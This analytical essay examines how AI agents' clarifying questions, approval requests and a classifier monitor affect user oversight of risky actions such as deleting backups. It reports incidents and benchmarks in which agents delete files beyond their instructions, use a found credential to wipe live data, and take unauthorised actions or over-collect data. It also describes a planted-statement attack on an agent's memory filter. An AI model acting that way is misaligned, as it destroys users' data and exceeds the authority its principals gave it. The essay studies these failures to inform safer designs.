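| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 7.6 | 0.05 |

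When the stakes are low, asking is worthwhile at all of these error rates, but when they are high, it would be barely worthwhile even at the most accurate group's rate. A user answering for their own company would presumably take more care than a crowd worker describing a product they had no intention of buying. But the crowd workers had read the relevant facts moments earlier, while a user may not have opened the retired machine's folder for two years.

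Zou and colleagues also found that the errors were concentrated in a small set of questions, which people almost always got wrong, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous. A second person would probably misread such a question too, so rewording it would be better than asking someone else. The participants' behaviour did not reveal which answers were wrong. They took an average of 6.6 seconds over correct answers, 7.1 over wrong ones and 10.8 when they were unsure. In the version where the system ignored their answers, 98% said afterwards that the questions were easy.

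Tests of AI agents mostly leave out such mistakes because the simulated user has the correct answers, as in *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents. But simulated users do sometimes fail to answer. Pranav M R and colleagues checked the replies that their two trained assistants received. The simulated user had no preference in 15% of replies to one assistant and 17% to the other, and deflected the question in 5% and 15%, respectively. These replies waste a turn but don't mislead the assistant. A real user with no preference might choose an option anyway to end the conversation.

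Sometimes the user answers correctly and the agent makes the mistake. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use apps, describes agents that asked several questions at once and then lost track of which reply belonged to which question. A user who replies "yes, no, a year" to three questions about backups relies on the agent to match each answer to the right question. The e in the formula has to include the risk of a mismatch.

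An agent can avoid some of these errors by asking users only what they want and looking up the facts itself. For example, it can search for a second copy of the folder, which is more reliable than relying on the user's memory.

### Preferences formed by the question

So far, a wrong answer has meant one that doesn't match what the user wants. That assumes the user wants something definite before the agent asks. In the 1980 essay *Knowing What You Want*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein call it an article of faith among researchers that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out without changing. All three went on to argue that people often form a preference while answering.

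Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews the evidence, including an experiment that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. Gamblers considered pairs of bets such as this one, using chips worth 25 cents:

- The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

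Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When gamblers chose between them, they split about evenly. When they were later asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher, which contradicts their choice because people should put a higher price on the bet they prefer.

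Slovic argues that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas the odds matter most when they choose. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They tested 13 possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people made the same decision repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. Someone deciding once whether to delete a folder has none of these aids.

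The same thing happens outside gambling. In another study that Slovic describes, people compared two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. Their figures implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. An agent's choice of question could have a similar effect. Asking "Do you want to keep the old copies or free up the disk?" may favour caution, while asking "How much would you pay each month to keep the old copies?" may favour thrift.

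Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people have basic values but have to work out from them what they want in a specific case, using cues that may be helpful, irrelevant or manipulative. A user may care about complying with tax law without having decided how many monthly backups to keep. An agent's question is one of the cues the user relies on to decide.

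A preference formed this way may not last as long as the deletion it leads to. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted as they made a decision, but had returned to where they started a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. If the user seems to be making up their mind on the spot, the agent could ask again later, in different words, and leave the files alone if the answers conflict. Consistent answers would be better evidence of a stable preference than a single reply, though not proof.

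### Options and forgotten objectives

Many clarifying questions offer a choice of answers, and the choices can affect the reply. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a prepared list of 28. The 62 who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average but ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written down.

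When the students ranked the objectives, 71% found that they had left out at least one of their own top five, and 10% had left out the most important one. All of them had already chosen a business school, so the subject wasn't new to them. A user who is asked "Is there anything here you want to keep?" may likewise forget the tax records, even if those matter most to them of anything on the server.

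The list may also have influenced some students to tick an objective because it sounded like it ought to matter. The rankings make it unlikely that this explains the whole difference, but they came after the students had seen the list. An agent's list could have even more influence, because it may leave out what the user wanted and the user may assume it is complete.

The options offered to the user may not even be real. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a method in which a model compares several of its own answers and asks the user about the differences. This worked well when the answers reflected real alternatives, such as the football and rugby World Cups. But when the answers differed because the model was making things up, it sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain them, which could confuse the user. A user who trusts the agent might pick one of the invented meanings.

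Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, looked for ways to help people remember their objectives. Naming categories of objectives helped, as did warning people that they had left out something important and challenging them to do better. Showing them sample objectives helped less. An agent could apply these findings by asking, "People often forget something at this point. Is there anything you need to keep for legal, financial or personal reasons?"

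### Questions that help people find out what they want

If people often don't know what they want until someone asks, that is also a reason to ask. Slovic cites a proposal that survey designers should work as architects, who help people build a considered view, rather than as archaeologists, who try to dig up an existing one. He also describes the philosopher MacLean's concern about informed consent in medicine. Doctors help shape a patient's preference when they explain the options, and MacLean argued that they should do this deliberately, without dominating the patient, in a longer and more interactive conversation than usual.

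In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could hold such a conversation. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Others spent five minutes with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or presented invented cases for them to judge. In the test on articles, two further groups labelled existing examples.

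Participants then judged a new set of cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had written or said. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, and in 7 of 10 on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the advantage on the ethics of stealing was not statistically significant. Participants generally found the conversations no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and said the questions raised considerations they had not thought of.

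The email task shows why a stated rule can be a poor guide. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one ending in ".edu". On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, though that may have been chance. Only the invented cases improved its predictions significantly. They may have worked better because people can find it easier to judge an example than to foresee everything a rule will exclude. Similarly, a user who says "delete everything older than a year" may change their mind on hearing that this includes the 2023 tax return.

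Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" judgements among people who had talked to GPT-4 with the share among people who had written a paragraph, and saw no effect. This suggests that the questions didn't push everyone in the same direction. However, the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out across a group, and people who wrote a paragraph also had to think about their preferences, so their answers may have shifted too.

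In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and reported less need to double-check the response. But they did not rate the response significantly more useful, giving it 5.6 out of 7, compared with 5.4 among people who got no questions. Feeling understood is therefore weak evidence that a question drew out what someone wanted.

The experiments by Li and colleagues support the view that questions can help people discover their preferences, and the casino experiment shows that the form of a question can also determine the answer. An agent can apply both findings by asking about specific cases and avoiding loaded wording, but it still can't count on reaching the 98.4% accuracy that the irreplaceable backups require.

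### Who may answer

A user may know what they want and still not be entitled to decide. Suppose a user accurately tells the agent that they want the retired machine's folder deleted, but there is a 5% chance that it belongs to another department, which would lose 5,000 without it. The expected value of deleting it is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5,000, or −240.5. Asking more about the user's wishes won't improve that figure. The agent has to find out who owns the folder, from the server's records or from the other department.

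The operator may also disagree with the user. If the operator has banned deletions, a user's "yes" doesn't lift the ban. The agent can explain the limit and suggest asking the operator. If the operator allows deletion after thirty days and the user wants to keep everything for a year, the agent can usually follow the user, because the operator permits deletion but doesn't require it.

The agent can't always resolve a conflict between the operator's rule and the user's by following the more cautious one. Some operators have to delete certain data, for instance because they promised customers that they would. Keeping the files would then break the operator's rule, and deleting them would break the user's. Only someone with authority over both the operator's rule and the files can settle such a conflict. A clarifying question to the user would at best reveal that it exists.

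An agent also needs to check that an answer originated with the person it asked. Hossain and colleagues tested attacks in which someone planted a false statement in a document and the user later pasted that statement into the conversation. A filter that trusted everything from the user's side let 43.6% of these attacks succeed, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE, which also considered the conversation history. The filter did slightly better than CAPTURE against statements that came straight from documents. When attackers tailored their wording to CAPTURE, their overall success rate against it rose from 11.5% to 24.7%, about the same as against the filter.

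Hossain and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover attacks on the user's answer, because they assume that nobody can tamper with it. That assumption may be reasonable when a user has just logged in and is typing replies. It is harder to defend if the agent sends its question to a shared mailbox, where anyone with access could approve the deletion. Their system also has a safety limit that no preference in the agent's memory of the user can change, even if the preference is genuine. An operator could protect a ban on deletions in the same way.

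Sometimes nobody is there to answer. On a benchmark that offered no way to ask the user, CAPTURE set doubtful statements aside without acting on them. In normal use, it discards such a statement after 14 days unless something confirms it. The equivalent for the backups is to leave the files where they are, because a user who hasn't answered hasn't given permission.

If the user will be back on Monday and can be relied on to answer correctly, waiting to ask is worth 8 minus the loss from the delay. When a mistake loses 50, waiting is better than deleting now if the delay loses less than 4. When a mistake loses 5,000, deleting now is worth −491, so almost any delay is preferable.

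The exception is an emergency, such as a disk that will fill up overnight and take down the company's website, at a loss of 600. Doing nothing is then worse than deleting on a guess. Even so, the agent should first look for files it could safely remove under any reading of the instruction, such as exact duplicates. An operator can make such emergencies rarer by naming a deputy authorized to decide when the user is away.

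## How being asked changes what users check

A user who answers a question correctly still has to check what the agent does with the answer. Suppose the user has told the agent to keep the tax records. The agent asks how old a nightly copy must be before it can be deleted, and the user says a year. The agent then lists the files it plans to delete, applying the one-year cut-off correctly but including the tax records. Unless the user reads the list and notices them, the agent will delete the records.

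Answering the question might make the user read more closely, because it has drawn their attention to the subject, or less closely, because the matter now seems settled.

### An experiment with planted mistakes

*Is That Clear?* tested this with 180 people from an online research panel, most of whom used AI tools daily or weekly. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, a smart lock or a car, planning a trip to New York, renting an apartment, or arranging a group dinner. Every decision came with three firm requirements, such as having the smart lock installed within a week. An AI assistant then gave a recommendation of about 200 words, with one paragraph for each part of the decision.

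Half of the participants got the recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather fit the lock themselves or have someone do it, and the recommendation followed their answers. They rated the two questions 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 for usefulness.

Each person saw three recommendations. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. A faulty recommendation for the lock might fit the user's wish to install it but suggest one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the fault by comparing the recommendation with the list of requirements beside it, as the researchers had told them to. They could accept the recommendation unchanged, or mark paragraphs and write what they wanted changed.

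The table's last column gives the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the questions had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | No questions | Two questions first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | 0.003 |
| Time spent evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 s | 60.4 s | 0.024 |
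| Opened at least one source | 46% | 37% | 0.22 |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Left the faulty paragraph unmarked | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Described the fault in writing | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Said later that they had noticed the fault | 50% | 40% | 0.075 |

People who had answered questions spent less time on the recommendation and accepted more of what they saw. All three measures related to the fault suggested that they were less likely to detect it, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that questions made people worse at spotting mistakes, though it was too small to rule that out. Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either.

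When the assistant asked questions first, acceptance rose about as much for faulty recommendations (13 points) as for correct ones (15 points). Some of that increase was justified, because the recommendations suited people better. Without questions, the assistant picked the user's preferences at random. Requests for a change based on personal taste fell from 19% of recommendations to 11% when it asked first. But a better fit doesn't justify the whole increase, because a recommendation that breaks a firm requirement is still wrong.

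Acceptance also depended on where the fault was. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the fault was in a part of the decision they had been asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere (p = 0.019). That 43% is close to the 39% among people who had answered no questions, so most of the extra acceptance concerned matters the assistant had asked about. Participants also described the fault in writing less often when they had been asked about that part (23% against 37%). In the backup example, the user would be most likely to miss a mistake in the list of nightly copies, because that is what the agent asked about.

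The researchers offer two explanations. The first, from grounding theory, is that people who answer a question and see their answer reflected in the result may treat that part of the task as settled. The second is that a paragraph shaped by the user's own choice looks carefully considered, so the user skims it. The experiment can't distinguish between them, because every question led to a paragraph that followed the answer. Greater familiarity with the topic may also have made people read faster.

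The experiment kept the number of faults the same in both groups, whereas a good question should reduce it. Suppose one file list in ten contains a fault, and users approve faulty lists at the rates in the table. Users who answered no questions would then approve a faulty list in 3.9% of jobs, and those who answered questions would do so in 5.2%. If each missed fault causes a loss of 5,000, the difference is an average loss of 65 per job. To offset that loss, the questions would have to reduce the share of faulty lists from 10% to 7.5%. Settling a real doubt about the cut-off date could easily do that, but asking what to name the log file would not reduce faults and might still make the user less careful.

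### Experts and higher stakes

Participants in *Is That Clear?* had little reason to be careful. They received £3 for a session that typically lasted 17 minutes, plus 20 pence for attentive answers, and ending up with the wrong lock had no consequences for them. Someone who would have to explain the loss of a company's tax records would probably spend longer reading the list.

Other features of the experiment made checking easier than it would be at work. The recommendations were short, the requirements were on the screen, and each fault directly contradicted one of them. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a fault of this kind, but only one found a factual error that contradicted a source. An agent that wrongly reports that a second copy of a folder exists makes the kind of error that fewer people found. Intending to check may not help much either, since 143 of the 180 participants said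 they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI.

Even experts can let an agent decide for them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. Participants, who didn't know its preference was random, chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

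More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Both options in that experiment were reasonable, so it measured deference rather than missed mistakes. It also didn't compare agents that asked clarifying questions with agents that didn't. But when an agent offers an expert two options and argues for one, the expert's answer may simply reflect the agent's preference. No experiment has yet tested whether clarifying questions make experts check high-stakes work less carefully, and existing evidence gives no strong reason to expect that expertise alone would prevent this.

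### Approval fatigue

Agents also interrupt users with approval requests, often dozens of times a day. Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the resulting "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of these requests. By August they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

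Users who approve nearly every request may still be checking carefully, because nearly every request may be harmless. Testing whether they are requires a request that a careful user would refuse. Anthropic had a research company run such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

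Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers approved most of these commands even early on.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They also worked in a test environment where a bad command could not hurt them, so they may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own files. But real users often avoid approval requests altogether. As of June 2026, 62% had at some point switched approvals off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals off.

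People had learned to dismiss computer warnings long before AI agents. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about a site's encryption certificate, but only about a third of Firefox's. This gap suggests that people's response to a warning depends partly on its design, although the two browsers' users may also have differed in other ways. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since an alert can be irrelevant to the patient.

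### Handing approvals to a second model

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic offers auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. The classifier checks everything else in a quick first pass that flags anything suspicious, then rechecks flagged actions in a slower second pass.

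The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

In one of Anthropic's examples, which resembles the backup instruction, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode is designed to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The check thus depends partly on blast radius, whereas in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* blast radius had almost no effect on whether agents acted.

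Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that the tester approved. Testers stopped only 6 that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. With testers this inattentive, adding a human to the classifier increases the share of commands blocked by about half a percentage point.

Auto mode did less well on mistakes agents had made in real work. In Anthropic's March tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly range from under 10% to about 30%.

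In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the change's history. Clarifying questions could make this error more likely by producing more statements that look like consent. A user who answers "Yes, a year" has confirmed only the cut-off date, but the classifier might take the answer as permission to delete the directory that contains the copies.

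Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The experiment with testers suggests that an approval request in the middle of other work is not enough for this review.

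### When Claude Code stops and when users step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines clarifying questions and user supervision outside experiments, using data from about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions recorded before auto mode existed. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

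The table shows the most common reasons on each side.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
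| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about one stop in eight was for a vague or incomplete request. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and those are the cases where an agent's own preference could most easily sway the user, as it did with the 50 analysts.

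As users gained experience, they more often let Claude Code run without any approvals. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company calls the second approach a form of active monitoring. It argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

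The interruption rate is only indirect evidence of monitoring. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them, and Claude Code's settings at the time steered new users towards approvals. People who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from those who gave up early. Users often interrupted for reasons other than catching a mistake, such as when the agent was slow or they already had what they needed. The study didn't measure how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

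Anthropic acknowledges further limits. Claude sorted the sessions and the reasons for stopping, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations because of privacy rules. Claude may also have asked unnecessary questions or stopped at the wrong moments, so the rise in questions on complex tasks doesn't show that it noticed the right gaps. Nearly all the sessions involved software, where people can test a result before they release it. Monitoring may work less well in law or medicine, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

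Monitoring is also a poor defence against a single irreversible step, such as deleting a folder, because the user has no chance to object unless the agent pauses first. A user watching an agent rewrite a program for half an hour, by contrast, has many chances to object.

### Getting users to inspect the result

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. In a sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. An agent that requested approval only for those would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions. This assumes that the agent can recognise irreversible actions, and some of the sampled actions may have been simulated. Less frequent requests should also tire users less, but testers caught only 17% of dangers early in a session, which suggests that even a fresh user misses most of them when facing a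 yes-or-no request.

It may help to ask users to approve a plan instead of each action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual approval requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't prove that they find more mistakes in plans, but it shows they don't approve everything they see. A plan to "remove old backups, including the retired machine's folder" also tells the user more than the command that carries it out.

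*Is That Clear?* recommends that the assistant ask a question after the work as well as before it. This question would ask the user to compare the proposal with a particular requirement, rather than just "Is this all right?" For the backups, the agent could ask, "Which of these folders contain records you have to keep by law?", which the user can't answer with a reflexive "yes". The researchers note that in earlier experiments, prompts to deliberate made people rely less on wrong AI advice, but people liked these prompts less. They suggest saving them for matters where extra scrutiny is most valuable.

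They also suggest that systems run extra checks on whatever a clarifying question covered, since users seem to check those parts least. The agent asked about nightly copies, so it could compare that part of the file list with everything the user has said. It could also show which requirements it has checked and which parts rest on assumptions. But a tick beside "backups: discussed" could do harm by strengthening the impression that nobody needs to look again.

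The experiment tested none of these remedies, and all of them require users' attention, which is limited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produce. Users can't inspect all of that, so an agent has to direct them to the few items whose loss would matter most. In the backup example, the one folder that has no other copy should be at the top of the list, not below 365 nightly copies.

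## From an agreed instruction to a safe action

An agent can delete files that aren't on the approved list even after the user has answered every question correctly and read the list before approving it. The command the agent writes may cover more files than the list did, or a folder on the list may link to an unexpected location. Several people reported losing files to agents in 2026, and few of these losses seem to have begun with an unclear instruction.

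### Incidents of 2026

The most detailed account concerns a developer who used Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the mirror, which contained 614 Windows junctions, folders that point to another location, in this case the developer's working files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it was supposed to delete only about 7,300. It also destroyed the file contents and history stored in the project's Git repository, which might have been used to restore the files deleted by mistake.

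TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a single Reddit post, since deleted, and nobody has independently verified it. If it is accurate, no ordinary clarifying question would have helped. The developer had already said not to touch the originals, and would have said yes to "Clear out the mirror?" because that was the task. The agent needed to know where the 614 folders led, and it could have found this out more reliably by checking the computer than by asking the developer.

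Two other reported losses also look like errors of execution. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup. An approval request that named the directory might have prevented the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision". This usually means that two parts of a program used the same name for different things, and an agent can't ask about such a clash unless it notices it.

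*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor was troubleshooting a test system when it found an infrastructure token, a credential for managing servers. The agent then reportedly deleted the live data and backups of the company PocketOS. Asking whether it could use the token, and what the token gave access to, would have been useful if the question had reached someone who knew the answer. If the agent had not had access to the token, it would not have needed to ask.

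The cause of the remaining case is unknown. In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026) reports that he returned to a message in which Claude admitted deleting his files, including his current syllabus and his 2023 constitutional law notes. Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't finished the edits. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files.

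Cross lists a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools and overly broad permissions as possible causes. The Tom's Hardware article *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology for its "own carelessness", but a model's explanation of its own error is weak evidence of what went wrong. Renumbering pages doesn't require deleting anything, so Baude's instruction left nothing about deletion to clarify. Asking for approval before deleting anything would probably have saved the files, because Claude would have had to wait until Baude got back from lunch.

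### How often agents exceed their authority

News reports can't show how common such failures are. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and developed them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in areas such as travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they specified the user's instruction, what counted as completing it, and particular actions the user had not authorised. The test environment never blocks these actions, and the agent can always finish the task without them. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but may not post there from the user's account.

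Zhang and colleagues tested four 2026 models in three frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one GPT-5.6 Sol configuration to 26.6% for one GLM 5.3 configuration. More reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at the low level and 19.1% at the higher one. Unauthorised actions also occurred in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within its authority.

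The tasks put agents under 14 kinds of pressure. Some come from the instruction itself, such as a vague scope or an earlier order that has expired but still seems to apply. Others come from the surroundings, such as an urgent-looking item next to the one the user mentioned, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. An agent may also have to read so much that it loses an early detail that limited the task. For example, it could be told to "keep the tax records" and then have to read thousands of file names.

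Only two of the 14 pressures involve an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under attack (17.6%). In 91 other pairs, they did so at similar rates whether the action would cause direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), and the difference may be due to chance. This is consistent with UnderspecBench, where danger hardly affected whether agents acted.

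Agents could also consult a simulated user, who was instructed to refuse any unauthorised action they proposed. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The rate of unauthorised action was 14.0% in those runs, compared with 21.6% in the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, but this doesn't show that consulting the user caused it. Agents may have been more likely to consult the user on tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway.

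Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that asked still exceeded their authority in one run in seven. On these figures, the agent had consulted the user in nearly a quarter of the runs with an unauthorised action. It may have asked about something else, or asked only after it had acted. A real user might also have approved some of the actions that the simulated user refused.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gradually take more access than a job requires. Each of the 648 tasks in its benchmark offers a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact details it needs, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Agents can drift by taking data they shouldn't, using the wrong tools, widening the task or carrying on after they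 should have stopped.

The six most capable of the 13 models completed at least 90% of the tasks but drifted in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks and drifted in 57% of runs, and it completed the task without drifting in only 40%. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in just 3% of runs, but mostly because it did so little, completing only 27% of the tasks. Collecting too much data was the most common failing in nearly every model, and it tended to happen early in a run. Adding a separate planning stage cut one model's drift from 61% to 8%, but its success rate in the runs without drift fell from 94% to 23%.

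These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took one of the planned shortcuts. The permitted route may also have been impractical in some tasks. A human reviewer found it feasible in only 14 of 20 sampled tasks, although at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks without drifting.

The finding about data collection matters for the backups because the agent might open payroll or tax files to judge whether they are worth keeping. Asking the user which files to delete doesn't establish which files the agent is allowed to read.

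### Reading an instruction back

Aviation and medicine use a routine called read-back, even for instructions that seem clear to everyone. When an air-traffic controller assigns an altitude, the pilot repeats it and the controller listens for mistakes. A nurse who takes a laboratory result by telephone reads it back to the laboratory in the same way. The receiver does this every time, however sure they are, so read-back, unlike a clarifying question, can expose a misunderstanding that the receiver hasn't noticed.

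When an agent repeats an instruction word for word, that is almost no evidence that it understood, although Clark and Schaefer's account of conversation ranks such repetition as the strongest evidence of understanding. Pilots and nurses repeat figures to show that they heard them correctly, but a typed command arrives intact, and a language model can repeat "delete the old backups" without having worked out which backups to delete. The agent should instead state its interpretation, such as "I will delete the 365 nightly copies and keep the retired machine's folder."

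Read-back doesn't catch a mistake by the sender. If the laboratory has opened the wrong patient's record, the nurse will repeat the wrong result correctly. An agent would likewise correctly repeat the name of a folder that the user wrongly believes is duplicated. Read-back also works only if the sender listens to it, which approval fatigue makes less likely. Finally, it doesn't check how the agent carries out the instruction. The developer who lost 48,000 files would have confirmed "I will clear out the mirror and leave the originals alone", since those were the instructions.

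### Checking the action itself

Other safeguards apply to the action instead of the wording. The table shows how four of them would handle different mistakes in the backup example.

| What goes wrong | Preview of exact targets | Holding files before deletion | Second person's approval | Enforced permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the retired machine's folder by mistake | Caught if the user reads the list | User can restore it | Caught if the approver reads the list | Blocked if the folder is read-only |
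| A folder points to live files | Caught only if the list shows real locations | User can restore them, after some disruption | Probably missed | Blocked if the live files are read-only |
| Tax records sit among the nightly copies | Caught only if the list identifies them | User can restore them until the hold ends | Caught if the approver knows about them | Missed |
| The user wrongly believes a second copy exists | Caught only if the list marks last copies | User can restore it until the hold ends | Caught if the approver knows better | Missed, unless last copies are protected |
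| Another department owns the folder | Caught only if the list shows owners | User can restore it until the hold ends | Caught if the approver is the owner | Blocked if permissions follow ownership |

A preview has to show where each file really is. If the clean-up script in the case of the 48,000 files had printed its targets first, it might have listed each file by its path inside the mirror, and every line would have looked right. Once the user approves the list, the agent should delete exactly those items, because running a broader command again could pick up files that were never on the list. It should stop if any of the items have changed since the user approved them.

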